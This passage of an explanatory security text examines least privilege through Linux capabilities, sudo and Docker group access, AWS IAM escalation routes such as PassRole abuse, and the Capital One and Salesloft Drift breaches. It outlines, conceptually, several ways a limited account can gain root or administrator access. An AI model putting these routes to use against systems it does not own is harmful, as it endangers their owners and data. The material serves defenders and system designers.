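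Whoever draws the graph can remove the false warning by representing the compiler as a passive object instead of a subject. Bishop and Snyder suggest doing this for a program known not to pass information on, but the algorithm cannot check that choice.

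## Linux: dividing the administrator's powers into pieces

In a Unix machine's access matrix, the row for root, the administrator's account, is effectively full. The kernel checks every request from an ordinary user's program, but programs running as root traditionally bypass all of those checks, according to the Linux manual page *capabilities(7)*. Linux inherited this arrangement from Unix.

Ordinary users sometimes need things that only root can do. For example, they can't open the file that holds everyone's scrambled passwords, but they have to be able to change their own. Unix handles this with set-user-ID-root programs, which run as root no matter who starts them. The password program's code lets users change only their own entries, but the kernel would let the program do anything. The program is a deputy like Tymshare's compiler, but with far broader permissions. If a bug lets a user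 take control of it, that user controls the machine.

When the administrator's powers are undivided, letting a program set the system clock also means letting it bypass the permission checks on every file (Kerrisk, *Linux Capabilities and Namespaces*, 2025).

### Forty-one pieces of root

In 1999, Linux 2.2 divided root's powers into units, called Linux capabilities, that the kernel can turn on and off separately for each program. Linux 6.13 had 41 of them. One lets a program change the owner of any file, and another lets it restart the machine. Since 2008, administrators have also been able to attach capabilities to a program's file, so that the program starts with only those capabilities, whoever runs it. Kerrisk attributes the nine-year delay to concerns about the design rather than technical obstacles.

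The name is misleading, because a Linux capability doesn't refer to any particular resource. A program that holds CAP_CHOWN, which allows it to change a file's owner, can use it on any file it names, so this is still ambient authority. A program can switch a capability off and turn it on again only for the requests that need it, much as Tymshare's compiler could switch between its two sets of permissions. But older programs weren't written to do this, so their capabilities stay on all the time.

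The Linux capability CAP_SYS_TIME is an example of the plan working. It lets a program set the system and hardware clocks, and nothing else. An attacker who took over a program with only this capability could set the clock wrong, which can put false times in logs and make valid security certificates look expired, but couldn't read or change other people's files.

It can be hard to tell which Linux capabilities a program needs. Kerrisk suggests consulting the manual, or running the program without any capabilities and seeing which requests fail. Requests can also fail for other reasons, though, and in extreme cases he recommends reading the kernel's source code.

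### Spengler's review

Dividing root's powers only limits damage if a program can't use one piece to get the others. Brad Spengler, who develops grsecurity, a set of security changes to the Linux kernel, examined this around the start of 2011 in a grsecurity post, *False Boundaries and Arbitrary Code Execution*. For each of the 35 Linux capabilities of the time, he considered what an attacker could do with an ordinary account and that capability alone. In the current version of the post, 19 of the 35 let the attacker gain full root.

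Other counts circulate because Spengler revised the post as readers sent corrections and new routes. A mailing-list message by dave (2011), in *Capabilities systems considered harmful*, quotes the total as 18. *Spengler* (2011), a notice on the Linux news site LWN, gives 20.

Three of the routes show how this happens:

- CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH lets a program read any file. That sounds right for a backup program, which has to read everything and change nothing. But the files include the scrambled passwords and root's login keys, and an attacker may be able to use either to log in as root.
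- With CAP_CHOWN, an attacker can become the owner of the password file. The owner of a file can edit it, so the attacker can replace root's password.
- CAP_SYS_BOOT sounds like permission to restart the machine. It also lets a program load a different kernel and start that instead, and a kernel of the attacker's choosing doesn't have to enforce any limits.

Spengler considers 16 of the 19 routes generally applicable. The other three depend on how the machine is set up. For example, CAP_IPC_OWNER gives a program access to memory and messages that other programs share, which leads to root only if a more powerful program relies on that data. A reader of a later LWN article objected that even some of the "generic" routes vary by machine, because on some machines the password file contains only a root password that works at the physical console.

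Spengler thought three more Linux capabilities would very likely, but not certainly, lead to root in practice. He knew of no route to root from the remaining 13, which include CAP_SYS_TIME, and listed them under the heading "No transitions known (to this author, yet)". As with the searches for leaks in the previous section, failing to find a route doesn't prove that none exists.

He also mostly tested the Linux capabilities one at a time, and some do more in combination. CAP_KILL lets a program stop any other program. An attacker could use it to shut down a network service and start a fake one that collects passwords. If the real service uses a low-numbered port, which Linux reserves for privileged programs, the attacker also needs CAP_NET_BIND_SERVICE, one of the 13 with no known route.

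On Spengler's machine, every system service that needed any Linux capability after starting up needed at least one of the 19. One of these services was cron, which runs users' programs at scheduled times. It needs the capability CAP_SETUID to switch to the account of the user who scheduled a program, but CAP_SETUID also lets it switch to root. Least privilege is hard to apply here because cron needs this capability to do its job. Spengler adds that the part of a service with this capability isn't necessarily exposed to the network.

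Giving up Linux capabilities may not effectively restrict a program that still runs as root. Root owns the system's program files, so the program can normally rewrite them even without capabilities, then wait for someone with more privileges to run one.

### The piece that kept growing

CAP_SYS_ADMIN is the broadest of the 19. A program needs it to change the machine's network name, but it also allows dozens of unrelated operations. One of these is mounting, which attaches a set of files at a chosen place in the system's directories. An attacker can mount a doctored program over a real one and wait for the administrator to run it.

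Kerrisk (2012), in *CAP_SYS_ADMIN*, counted how often the kernel's source code checks for each Linux capability, and called this one "the new root". Kerrisk (2019), in *The Linux capabilities model*, gave a later figure:

| Kernel version | Code counted | Checks for CAP_SYS_ADMIN |
|---|---|---|
| **2.2 (1999)** | without most hardware-specific code | 23 of 147 (16%) |
| **3.2 (2012)** | without most hardware-specific code | 167 of 552 (30%) |
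| **3.2 (2012)** | all | 451 of 1,167 (39%) |
| **5.2 (2019)** | all | over 45% |

Nobody seems to have published a newer count. The figures show how often the kernel checks for CAP_SYS_ADMIN, which is only a rough guide to how much power the capability gives.

Kerrisk's explanation is that developers who added privileged features to the kernel each had to choose a Linux capability to guard them, with little guidance and no coordination. One capability had "admin" in its name, which made it a natural choice for features that administrators would probably use. Creating a new capability for every feature would have left administrators with too many to manage.

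One reader of Kerrisk's article gave a better reason to keep adding powers to CAP_SYS_ADMIN. If a developer puts a new power under a narrow capability, every program that already has that capability gains the power at the next kernel update. The reader didn't want to check each new kernel to see what else his containers could do. Adding the power to CAP_SYS_ADMIN surprised nobody, because everyone already knew that it was practically equivalent to root.

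The manual page now tells kernel developers to avoid CAP_SYS_ADMIN where possible, to prefer an existing Linux capability to a new one, and not to create single-use capabilities. It says that CAP_SYS_PACCT, which only lets a program switch a type of record-keeping on or off, was probably a mistake. The advice against single-use capabilities is hard to reconcile with least privilege, which would favour such narrow ones.

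Kernel developers have since split off several parts:

| New Linux capability | Kernel version | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| **CAP_SYSLOG** | 2.6.37 | privileged operations on the kernel's message log |
| **CAP_BPF** | 5.8 | loading small programs that run inside the kernel |
| **CAP_PERFMON** | 5.8 | measuring performance |
| **CAP_CHECKPOINT_RESTORE** | 5.9 | saving a running program and resuming it later |

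A monitoring program can now get CAP_PERFMON instead of CAP_SYS_ADMIN. But the kernel still accepts CAP_SYS_ADMIN in place of the last three capabilities so that older programs keep working, and a program that holds it can do as much as before. The new capabilities also aren't always enough on their own. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) notes that loading a networking program into the kernel takes CAP_NET_ADMIN as well as CAP_BPF. CAP_NET_ADMIN is one of the three capabilities that Spengler thought would very likely lead to root.

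Splitting root's powers also achieves little if each part can still be used to gain full root access. Another reader of Kerrisk's article pointed out that forty capabilities equivalent to root are no better than ten, or one. He wanted developers to work out first which operations were both useful and safe to grant on their own.

### One editor and one group

Administrators often create the same problem without using Linux capabilities. Many delegate work with sudo, a program that lets chosen users run chosen commands as root. *Vulnerability advisory* (Mirch, 2025) describes sudo as a common way to implement least privilege.

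Suppose Alice has to maintain a web server's settings file, which root owns. The administrator writes a sudo rule that lets her run only one text editor as root. The editor can then open and save any file on the machine. Alice could use it to change root's password, or to edit sudo's rules and allow herself every command. Naming the settings file in the rule doesn't help if the editor can open other files once it is running. Many editors can also start other programs, which would run as root too.

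The rule limits which program Alice runs, but it needs to limit which files that program can change. A separate mode of sudo, called sudoedit, comes closer to what the administrator wanted. It makes a temporary copy of the settings file, runs the editor on the copy with Alice's own access, and writes the result back as root. The editor never has root's access, just as cat never needs access to all of a user's files. The settings may still be dangerous if they determine which programs the web server runs.

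The second example is Docker, which runs programs in containers. A container has its own view of files and other programs but shares the machine's kernel. Docker's background service runs as root by default. Users send it requests through a socket, a channel that only root and members of the "docker" group can use. Administrators add developers to this group so that they don't have to use sudo for every Docker command.

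Docker warns that membership in the `docker` group "grants root-level privileges to the user". A member can ask the Docker service to start a container that includes all of the machine's files, then run a program inside it as root and change any of them. In the access matrix, the member has permission only to write to a socket, but the service at the other end supplies the authority and does what its users ask. The service is working as designed, so it isn't a confused deputy. Docker can also run without root privileges, in which case membership no longer amounts to root.

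### What a partial division still stops

Several readers of the LWN notice defended Linux capabilities against Spengler. Suppose a bug lets an attacker choose which file a service writes to, but not control anything else the service does. If the service runs as root, the attacker can overwrite the password file. If it runs under an ordinary account with only CAP_SETUID, the kernel blocks that write. The attacker could still become root through CAP_SETUID, but would need a second bug to make the service use it. One defender thought the change worthwhile even if it blocked only 1% of the bugs that used to give root.

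The developers of PaX, a set of memory protections that Spengler distributes with grsecurity, replied in the same discussion that attackers who can run their own code inside a program can do anything the program can. If its Linux capabilities lead to root, it makes little difference that the program didn't start with all of them. Some of Spengler's routes to root require waiting for an administrator to type a password, and a defender considered two days of waiting a great improvement on an instant takeover. The PaX developers answered that two days, or even two years, is nothing to a real attacker.

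Both sides are right about the bugs they have in mind. But one of the defenders conceded that running the attacker's own code is probably the most common result of a security hole, which favours Spengler. The case for Linux capabilities is stronger for accidents, because nobody is trying to turn a limited power into full root access. A reader of Kerrisk's article used capabilities mainly to stop programs from accidentally using power he never meant them to have.

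Spengler also limits his own claim, excluding Linux capabilities that are part of a more elaborate containment scheme, such as one that hides other programs or applies a second set of access rules. The point of his post was that systems need such schemes, along with measures that stop attackers from running their own code.

Containers are now the usual example of this division. *Analysis of Docker Security* (2015) explains that Docker withholds many Linux capabilities by default, including the one for setting the system clock. Root inside such a container therefore has much less power than root on the machine. The container also can't reach most of the files that Spengler's routes rely on, unless someone has put them there.

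*Lic-Sec* (2020) tested attacks on the kernel from inside containers restricted by Docker-sec, a tool that monitors a container during a training period and allows the Linux capabilities the container uses. The attacks needed one of two capabilities. In 19 types of container, Docker-sec had withheld both, so the attacks failed. They succeeded in two other types, one of which ran IBM's DB2 database, because the software there used those capabilities, which Docker-sec had therefore allowed.

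*KubeCap* (2026), a study of Kubernetes, which runs containers across many machines, cites a related finding. Linux capabilities and other access rules did more to prevent escalation than the mechanisms that give each container its own view of the system and its own share of resources. A substantial fraction of real attacks still worked from inside containers with default settings.

### When the enforcement fails

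Alice's editor and membership in the Docker group give users root access even when every part of the system works correctly. In other cases, the permission granted is narrow enough, but a flaw in enforcement lets the user exceed it.

sudo had such a flaw in 2025. One of its options runs a command with a directory of the user's choice in place of the top of the file system. Miller (2025), in *CVE-2025-32463*, the notice from sudo's maintainer, warned that an attacker could use this option to run any command as root without appearing in sudo's rules at all. The affected versions started using files from the chosen directory before they had finished checking what the user was allowed to do. CSA Singapore's *Active Exploitation of CVE-2025-32463 in the Sudo Command-line Utility* says that attackers have reportedly used the flaw. Tightening the rules would not have stopped them, but updating sudo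 does. For Alice's editor it is the other way round, since no update to sudo will make her rule safe.

The kernel had a more serious flaw, which the security firm Theori found and named Copy Fail. According to Help Net Security's *Nine-year-old Linux kernel flaw enables reliable local privilege escalation (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026), it affected nearly every major version of Linux released since 2017. The kernel keeps copies of recently used files in memory. Any user who could read a file could change four bytes of the copy in memory and use this to become root. The access matrix correctly gave the user permission only to read the file, but the kernel failed to enforce that limit. The attack also worked from inside a container, because containers share the kernel.

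Theori traced the flaw to three changes that developers made in 2011, 2015 and 2017. Each was reasonable on its own, as the debugging code in Tymshare's compiler had been before someone added the licence. In October 2026, *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) reported six later flaws that had become public. One of them had a working attack that gave root access, and the kernel did not yet have a fix for it.

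Smaller grants can still help against flaws like these, because an attacker has to reach the faulty code to exploit it. Administrators who couldn't install the fix for Copy Fail immediately could block programs from opening the kind of socket that the attack needed. Attackers can reach some flaws only if they have a particular Linux capability. *KubeCap* lists one such flaw from 2022 under CAP_SYS_ADMIN and describes its impact as the compromise of a whole cluster, the group of machines that Kubernetes manages together.

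## Amazon's cloud: permissions that lead to more permissions

Companies that rent computers and storage from Amazon Web Services (AWS) can divide control of their accounts far more finely than Linux divides root. An administrator can let someone read a single folder or restart a single machine. But some of these small permissions let their holder obtain all the others, as many Linux capabilities do. SpecterOps, a security company, calls such permissions "administrator access wearing a disguise" in *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (2026), its announcement of a tool for finding them.

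### Users, roles and policies

A policy in AWS lists actions and the resources on which it allows them. Administrators attach policies to users, who have their own lasting logins, and to groups, whose members receive the group's permissions. A role has policies too, but no login. A setting on each role determines who may take it on, and anyone who does receives temporary credentials with the role's permissions.

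Programs also get their access from roles. Suppose a company wants a program to compile sales figures every night. It can use Lambda, an AWS service that runs small programs called functions. The function has to read the sales files, so the developer who sets it up chooses a role for it. AWS calls this passing a role to a service. For most services, the developer passes the role once, during setup, and the service takes on that role whenever it needs to.

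This lets a program have access that its developer lacks. A developer could, for example, set up a payroll function without having permission to read salaries herself. But she also writes the function's code, which can do anything the role allows, including copying the salaries to a place where she can read them.

Amazon therefore requires a separate permission, PassRole, to choose a role for a program. Without that check, Lambda would be a confused deputy, because anyone who could start a function could make Lambda use any role available to it. PassRole is still less strict than the older take-grant model and Lampson's copy flag, which let a party pass on only the rights it held. A developer with PassRole can give her function a role that she isn't allowed to take on herself.

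Someone who can pass a role to a program, and can also write and run that program, can do about as much as the role allows. AWS tells administrators not to let users pass a role with more permissions than they want those users to have. A company that doesn't want its developers reading salaries should have someone else check the payroll function's code and set up the function.

### Working out what a user can reach

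Suppose Dana, a developer, has separate AWS permissions to pass any role to Lambda, create functions and run them. The two roles in the account that Lambda can use are Reports, which can read the sales files, and Maintenance, which can edit policies. Dana's own policy doesn't let her do either.

Working out what Dana can reach means starting with her permissions, adding everything they lead to, and repeating this until a round adds nothing new. In the first round, she can start a function with either role and use it to read the sales files and edit policies, although the permission to edit policies still belongs to Maintenance. In the second, she can have the function rewrite her own policy to allow every action in the account. She then has those permissions herself and keeps them after she deletes the function.

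| Round | Dana may pass any role | Dana may pass only Reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | pass roles, start functions | pass Reports, start functions |
| **1** | also read sales files and edit policies | also read sales files |
| **2** | also do everything else in the account | nothing new |

The administrator could break this chain by letting Dana pass only the Reports role. Forbidding her to start functions would also break it, but then she couldn't do her job. Taking policy editing away from Maintenance would disrupt whatever work the company created that role for. AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer site, gives a sample policy that names one role and the one service that may receive it. Naming only the service wouldn't help here, because Dana could still pass Maintenance to Lambda.

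In an AWS policy, a single asterisk can stand for any role. The AWS Security Blog advises against using one with PassRole in most cases, because it could lead to unintended privilege escalation.

The 1976 undecidability proof does not rule out this calculation, which follows a fixed list of known edges through a finite account and so must eventually stop. But the calculation can miss routes that are not on the list. For example, if Dana could also replace the code of existing functions, she could take over one that already ran with Maintenance. She would not need to pass a role, so limiting her to passing Reports would not stop her.

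### Catalogues of escalation routes

In 2018 Spencer Gietzen of Rhino Security Labs, a company that tests clients' security by attacking their systems, listed 21 routes by which a user with limited access could gain more, in some cases full control. Rhino Security Labs' *AWS IAM Privilege Escalation* credits earlier research by CyberArk on what it called "shadow admins". Dana's route is number 15. Another testing company tried out all 21, as Bishop Fox's *Escalator to the Cloud* describes, and Rhino Security Labs later added three more. By 2021 a set of practice exercises covered 31 routes. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) presents a public catalogue of 65, and sorts routes into five categories:

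| Category | What the user does | Why this gives more access |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-escalation** | rewrites a policy that applies to them | the new policy can allow anything |
| **Access to another user or role** | creates a login key for another user | the user can act as that other user |
| **Passing a role to something new** | starts a program with a stronger role | the program's code has the role's permissions |
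| **Changing something that has a role** | replaces an existing function's code | the new code has the function's role |
| **Finding credentials** | reads settings where someone left a key | the key may belong to a stronger user |

Datadog had not yet added any routes of the last kind, because it was unsure whether they belonged in the catalogue.

A permission can allow more than its name suggests. AWS keeps several versions of a policy, only one of which is in force. Adding a version and choosing which one is in force require separate permissions. But a user with only the first permission can still put a new version into force, because the request that adds it has an option to do so at once, and AWS doesn't require the second permission for that.

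Part of the growth from 21 to 65 may come from how people count routes. Datadog lists replacing a function's code as one route, and replacing the code and then running the function as another. But Amazon also keeps adding services, and many of them accept roles. One newer route involves passing a role to a tool that runs code for AI agents. The lists also missed some routes through older services. A route through CloudFormation, which sets up other AWS resources from a template, was well known, but nobody had documented a close variant that sets up many copies at once.

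A route in the catalogue may not work in a given account. Someone who can replace function code gains nothing if the account has no functions, or if none of them has a role. They gain administrator access directly only if one of those roles has it and the function runs after the change. A tool that ignores this permission will therefore miss real routes, but flagging it everywhere will raise many false alarms.

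Several tools now do Dana's calculation for a whole account by treating its users, roles and permissions as a graph. According to Prowler's *Attack Paths*, the documentation for one of them, this reveals chains that checks on individual settings can't detect. SpecterOps also uses a graph and claims that its tool produces almost no false positives. This is the vendor's own claim, and a tool with no false positives could still miss many routes.

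Datadog's tests suggest that scanning tools often miss escalation routes. In 2021, each of four open-source tools found between 14 and 22 of the 31 routes then in the practice set. Every open-source tool that Datadog evaluated missed the same 27 of the 65 routes in the 2025 catalogue. haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* reports coverage from 7% to 93%, but its author also wrote one of the five tools, cloud-audit, and 25 of the 57 routes came from that tool's catalogue. On the other 32, Prowler did best, while Cloudsplaining found 20, PMapper 14 and CloudFox one. The tools have different main purposes, so a low score doesn't make one useless, but a clean result from any of them is weak evidence that an account has no escalation routes.

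Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding Labs* describes more than 100 deliberately flawed setups that companies can build in their own accounts. Most involve privilege escalation. A security team can use one to test whether its tools detect a particular attack route.

### Capital One: a role that needed no escalation

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, copied data that the US bank Capital One kept in Amazon's cloud, without needing any of the catalogued routes to more permissions. The bank counted about 100 million people affected in the United States and 6 million in Canada, according to CircleID's *Woman Charged with Capital One Data Theft Affecting 106 Million* (2019).

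In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (2019), an FBI agent described how the theft worked. A misconfigured firewall let commands from outside reach one of the bank's servers. The first command obtained credentials for a role whose name ended in "WAF-Role". A WAF, or web application firewall, is a program that filters requests to a website. The second command used the role to list more than 700 "buckets", Amazon's term for storage folders. The third copied the contents of the buckets that the role had permission to read. The data came mostly from credit card applications and included about 120,000 Social Security numbers and 77,000 bank account numbers.

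*Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, calls the technique server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a server to send a request of the attacker's choosing. The bank's server was therefore a confused deputy in the first step, when it fetched its own credentials for the attacker. After that, Amazon's storage service only had to follow the bank's policy, because the request came with valid credentials for a role that was allowed to read the data.

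The firewall probably didn't need so much access. Capital One told the FBI that the role did not ordinarily list buckets. Between 1 January and 20 July 2019, the role opened one of the stolen files only once, during the theft on 22 March. The role may still have needed some of the data, but a program that filters web traffic has no obvious reason to read millions of card applications.

A search for routes to administrator access wouldn't flag a role just because it could read those applications. To find this problem, Capital One would have had to start from the data and ask who could read it. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues on Google's practice, recommends that a company always be able to answer that question as well as the more usual one, whether a given user can reach a given piece of data. That usual question is essentially the one Saltzer and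 Schroeder ask about O'Hara and file X.

Before her trial, Thompson argued that the servers had authorized her by automatically giving her the credentials. Judge Robert Lasnik of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington rejected this argument in his *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss Counts 2 Through 8* (2022). He wrote that only a computer's owner or a similar authority can give authorization, and that being technically able to get in is not authorization. He also quoted the indictment, which said the roles "had permission to view and copy data". Amazon's storage service couldn't distinguish technical access from authorization, because it had only the credentials and the policy to go on.

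A jury convicted Thompson of seven federal crimes in June 2022. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions* (2022) adds that she had taken data from more than 30 organisations, and that Capital One paid an $80 million fine and $190 million to settle customers' lawsuits.

Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren argued that Amazon shared the blame, writing that it knew about this kind of forgery and that its competitors had dealt with the threat years earlier. Amazon replied, according to PubKGroup's *Senators Push for FTC Probe into Amazon over Capital One*, that the forgery was only one of many steps and that Thompson could have used other methods. Amazon had an interest in saying so, but if it was right, the extent of the role's permissions mattered even more. Fewer permissions would have limited the damage however she obtained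 the role's credentials, while blocking the forgery would have closed just one way to get them.

### Why organizations grant too much

As with Solitaire's score file, administrators often have to decide what a program can access before anyone knows exactly what it will need. A function that compiles sales figures may also need refund data if a manager asks for it next month. It's easier to allow access to the whole storage area at the start than to change the policy after every such request.

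Broad grants can also grow without anyone changing them. The AWS Security Blog shows a policy that lets a user pass every role whose name begins with "DevTeam". If a colleague later creates a powerful role called DevTeamAdmin, the user can pass that too. The administrator who approved the original policy might never learn about the new role.

People notice a missing permission almost immediately, because the program stops or the user sees an error, and someone complains to the security team. Barrett and colleagues describe the work these complaints create. Explaining a refusal in detail would let users solve more problems themselves, but it could also help an attacker work out the policy. A permission that a program doesn't need causes no error, so it can go unnoticed. Capital One learned of the theft nearly four months after it happened, and only because a stranger emailed the bank about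 a file on the programming site GitHub.

Companies also grant broad access when they lack good tools. Barrett and colleagues mention small companies that let customer service staff see every customer's records, either because this is efficient or because the company has no finer controls. In another of their examples, a company has to let its analysts read and change real user data because it has no proper test system.

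Permissions then accumulate as people change jobs and projects end. Removing one could break something that nobody remembers, while the benefit is preventing an attack or accident that may never happen. Some companies don't remove access when people leave. Judge Lasnik's order cites an earlier case in which an employer had left a former employee's login active.

Most of the evidence on how common this is comes from companies that sell remedies. Unit 42, the research arm of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, writes that cloud users commonly grant more permissions than they need. That is very plausible but hard to estimate independently. Researchers would need the policies and activity logs of many companies, and would have to decide how long a permission must go unused before it counts as unnecessary.

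### Policies from logs, and caps

One remedy, called policy mining, is to record what a program does for a few months and then remove the permissions it didn't use. This could have helped in both cases above. If Dana had only ever passed Reports, a policy based on her activity would let her pass nothing else. If Capital One had based its firewall's policy on the first eleven weeks of 2019, the role would presumably have lost the ability to list buckets. It might also have lost access to some of the stolen files, depending on how finely the policy distinguished between them.

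Logs record what a program did, which may differ from what it needs to do. Three months of logs may leave out the annual accounts or the restoration of a backup, and a program whose permissions are based on those logs will then fail when it has to do these tasks. Longer logs include more of these rare tasks but are also more likely to include mistakes and attacks. The theft would have counted as normal use under a policy based on Capital One's logs for the whole of March. Docker-sec's training period for containers carries the same risk.

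Administrators can also set a cap, called a permissions boundary, on a user or role, which can then take an action only if both the boundary and its own policies allow it. A company can set similar limits on whole accounts. If Dana's boundary allowed only her ordinary work, her function could still rewrite her policy to permit everything, but she would gain nothing outside the boundary.

Dana's function would still have the permissions of Maintenance and could change the policies of users who had no boundary. If Maintenance could also edit boundaries, the function could remove hers. The cloud-audit documentation lists four permissions that let a holder remove or replace a boundary. To rely on a boundary, an administrator therefore has to check that the user it limits can't gain any of these permissions, which requires the same search for routes as before.

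A cap also has to allow everything its subject might legitimately need, so it is usually looser than a well-chosen policy. It works best against actions that a role should never take. For instance, a bank could bar its firewalls from reading card applications, but only if somebody thought of that rule in advance.

### Temporary access and approval at Google

Barrett and colleagues suggest that nobody should have permanent access to a company's most sensitive data. Instead, people get access for a limited time, such as an on-call shift, or request it when they need it. The system may require a second person's approval, a reason for the request, or both.

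The reason given for access should be something a program can check. If a support worker wants to see a customer's payment details, they give the number of a support case, and the system confirms that the details belong to the customer who opened the case. The system would reject an invented case number, but it might accept an invented explanation typed into a box.

Requiring approval works only if the approver is willing to refuse. Barrett and colleagues point out that an engineer may not feel able to reject a suspicious request from a manager, or from someone standing at the engineer's desk. They suggest letting approvers refer such requests to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent review a share of all approvals. An attacker may also be able to take over several employees' computers at once, because they all run the same software, and use one to approve a request made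 from another. For very risky operations, Google can require the person who made the request to confirm it on a specially secured phone. This doesn't stop a dishonest employee, who can confirm their own request.

The approver also has to understand what the request will do, which is easier if the permission is narrow. Suppose a program has to update the settings on a company's web servers. If it logs in to each server as the account that runs the website, it can also shut the site down for good, or read anything that account can read. Barrett and colleagues recommend building a small interface that can only accept a settings file, check it and restart the web server. An attacker who took over the updating program could still send harmful settings, so they suggest that the servers accept only files signed by a separate system.

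For emergencies, Google uses "breakglass" access, named after the fire alarms behind glass, which bypasses the normal authorization system completely. Only a few people should be able to use it, and their teams review each use afterwards. Colleagues are well placed to notice when someone keeps opening a resource they don't need. Without careful reviews, people may start using breakglass access every day. If a task regularly requires it, the normal tools often lack a safe way to do that task.

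All this slows people down and takes a lot of engineering work, and Barrett and colleagues don't recommend it for everything. For example, they defend giving engineers broad access to source code, because people then fix bugs outside their own area and are more likely to notice a colleague's inappropriate code. They base their support for the approach on Google's experience rather than on measurements of how much harm it prevented.

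A time limit also doesn't undo what someone does before it expires. If Dana gets permission for one hour to pass any role and start functions, she can use that hour to rewrite her own policy, and the new policy will still be there the next day. An approver might agree to the request, since both permissions look like ordinary development work. Temporary access also suits people better than programs that run continuously. A firewall runs at all hours with no one there to approve each request, so its administrators have to decide in advance what it may read.

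## The Salesloft Drift breach: access tokens held by another company

Companies also give access to programs that other companies run. Drift, a chatbot from the sales software firm Salesloft, talked to visitors on its customers' websites. Many customers connected it to their accounts at Salesforce, an online service where companies keep records of their customers, sales and support cases. Drift held a token for each connection. A token is a piece of data that a program presents to get access to an online service. In August 2025 attackers used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems.

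### How an outside application gets its access

Connections like Drift's use OAuth, a standard that lets a customer give an application access to an account without giving it a password. Suppose an administrator wants to connect a chatbot to her company's Salesforce account:

1. The chatbot's website sends her browser to Salesforce with a list of the access it wants.
2. She logs in to Salesforce, which shows her the list and asks her to approve it.
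3. Salesforce sends her browser back to the chatbot's website with a code that works once.
4. The chatbot's server exchanges the code for a token, using a secret of its own to prove which application it is.

The server then includes the token in every request it makes to Salesforce. The token's scope determines what the server can do with it, such as read contacts. Access tokens often expire within hours, so the server usually also gets a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without the administrator having to approve the connection again. A refresh token may last until somebody revokes it.

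The approval in step 2 only helps if the person understands what they are approving. *Microsoft Maps Three Salesforce Attack Paths Tied to a Year of ShinyHunters* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a campaign that began in mid-2025. Callers posing as IT support persuaded employees to approve an application that the attackers controlled and had disguised as one of Salesforce's own tools. Google lost data from one of its Salesforce accounts this way, mostly business contact details that were already public.

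An ordinary OAuth token is a "bearer token", meaning anyone who has it can use it. Salesforce checks that the token is genuine, still valid and sufficient for the request, but not who sent it. Saltzer and Schroeder's comparison of a capability to a key fits such a token well, except that a token is text and much easier to copy. Copying a Unix file descriptor's number, by contrast, gives another program no access.

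Drift also kept tokens for many customers, so an intruder there could reach all of them at once. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to minimize shared mechanisms was about programs on one computer, but it applies just as well to a supplier.

### From GitHub to hundreds of Salesforce accounts

Salesloft traced the breach to its account on GitHub, where it stored code. In a statement quoted by SecurityWeek, it said the attackers had access to this account between March and June 2025, when they downloaded material and added a guest user. They later got into the part of Amazon's cloud where Drift ran and took the tokens. Salesloft did not explain how they entered the GitHub account. CyberScoop's *Security leaders at Okta and Zscaler share lessons from Salesloft Drift attacks* reports that the company also did not explain how they got from there to the tokens.

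Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Google's report on the attack, date the use of the tokens against Salesforce to between 8 and 18 August at least. The main events were:

| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| **March to June** | attackers use Salesloft's GitHub account |
| **8 to 18 August** | attackers copy data from Salesforce accounts |
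| **9 August** | attackers read email in a few Google Workspace accounts connected to Drift |
| **20 August** | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's tokens for Salesforce |
| **23 August** | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare, one of the affected companies |
| **26 August** | Google publishes its report |
| **28 August** | Google warns that every token connected to Drift may be compromised |
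| **7 September** | Salesforce restores its connection to Salesloft, but not to Drift |

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organizations that the attack might have affected. Not all of them lost data. They included Okta, a company that sells login systems, where the stolen token didn't work. Zscaler, another security company, lost customers' names, contact details and licensing information, along with the text of some support cases. By the time CyberScoop compared the two companies' experiences, nearly 40 companies had publicly said the attack affected them.

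Cloudflare (2025), which runs services for websites, published the most detailed timeline. The attackers logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August and listed the kinds of data there. Over the next two days they studied how Cloudflare handled support cases, counted records and checked how much data they could request. On 16 August they counted the cases again. The next day they exported the text of the cases in just over three minutes and deleted the export job to hide what they had done, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from other logs.

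This was hard to detect because the requests used a valid token from an application the customer had approved. Microsoft (2026) studied this and similar attacks and found that monitoring people's logins gave companies little sign of what an application did afterwards.

Revoking the tokens on 20 August closed the route into Salesforce for every customer at once. (An operating system can revoke access in a similar way by routing it through a forwarder that the grantor can switch off.) By then, the theft was already over. Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce so that their old tokens would stop working, but Krebs on Security (2025) points out that the notice gave no indication that anyone had stolen the tokens. Cloudflare learned three days later that it was affected. It then disabled the account that Drift had used, removed all Salesloft software, disconnected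 every other outside application from Salesforce and reconnected them one by one with new credentials.

### Passwords in the support cases

Larsen and colleagues concluded that the attackers mainly wanted credentials. After exporting the data, the attackers searched it for Amazon cloud keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Some of these are easy to find automatically. The identifiers of long-term Amazon keys, for example, all begin with the same four letters.

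A customer who can't get a service to work may paste a log or settings file containing a key into a support case, even though Cloudflare doesn't ask for credentials. When Cloudflare searched the stolen text, it found 104 tokens for its own service. It replaced them all and found no sign that the attackers had used any.

Drift's token gave permission to read the cases, but not to act in the accounts of Cloudflare's customers. Its authority may still have extended to those accounts through the 104 tokens. To work out what the token could reach, Cloudflare would have had to know what customers had typed into years of support messages, and no policy or access matrix records that.

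When data contains a password or a bearer token, anyone who reads it gains the access that credential grants, so Bishop and Snyder's distinction between moving data and transferring permissions no longer holds.

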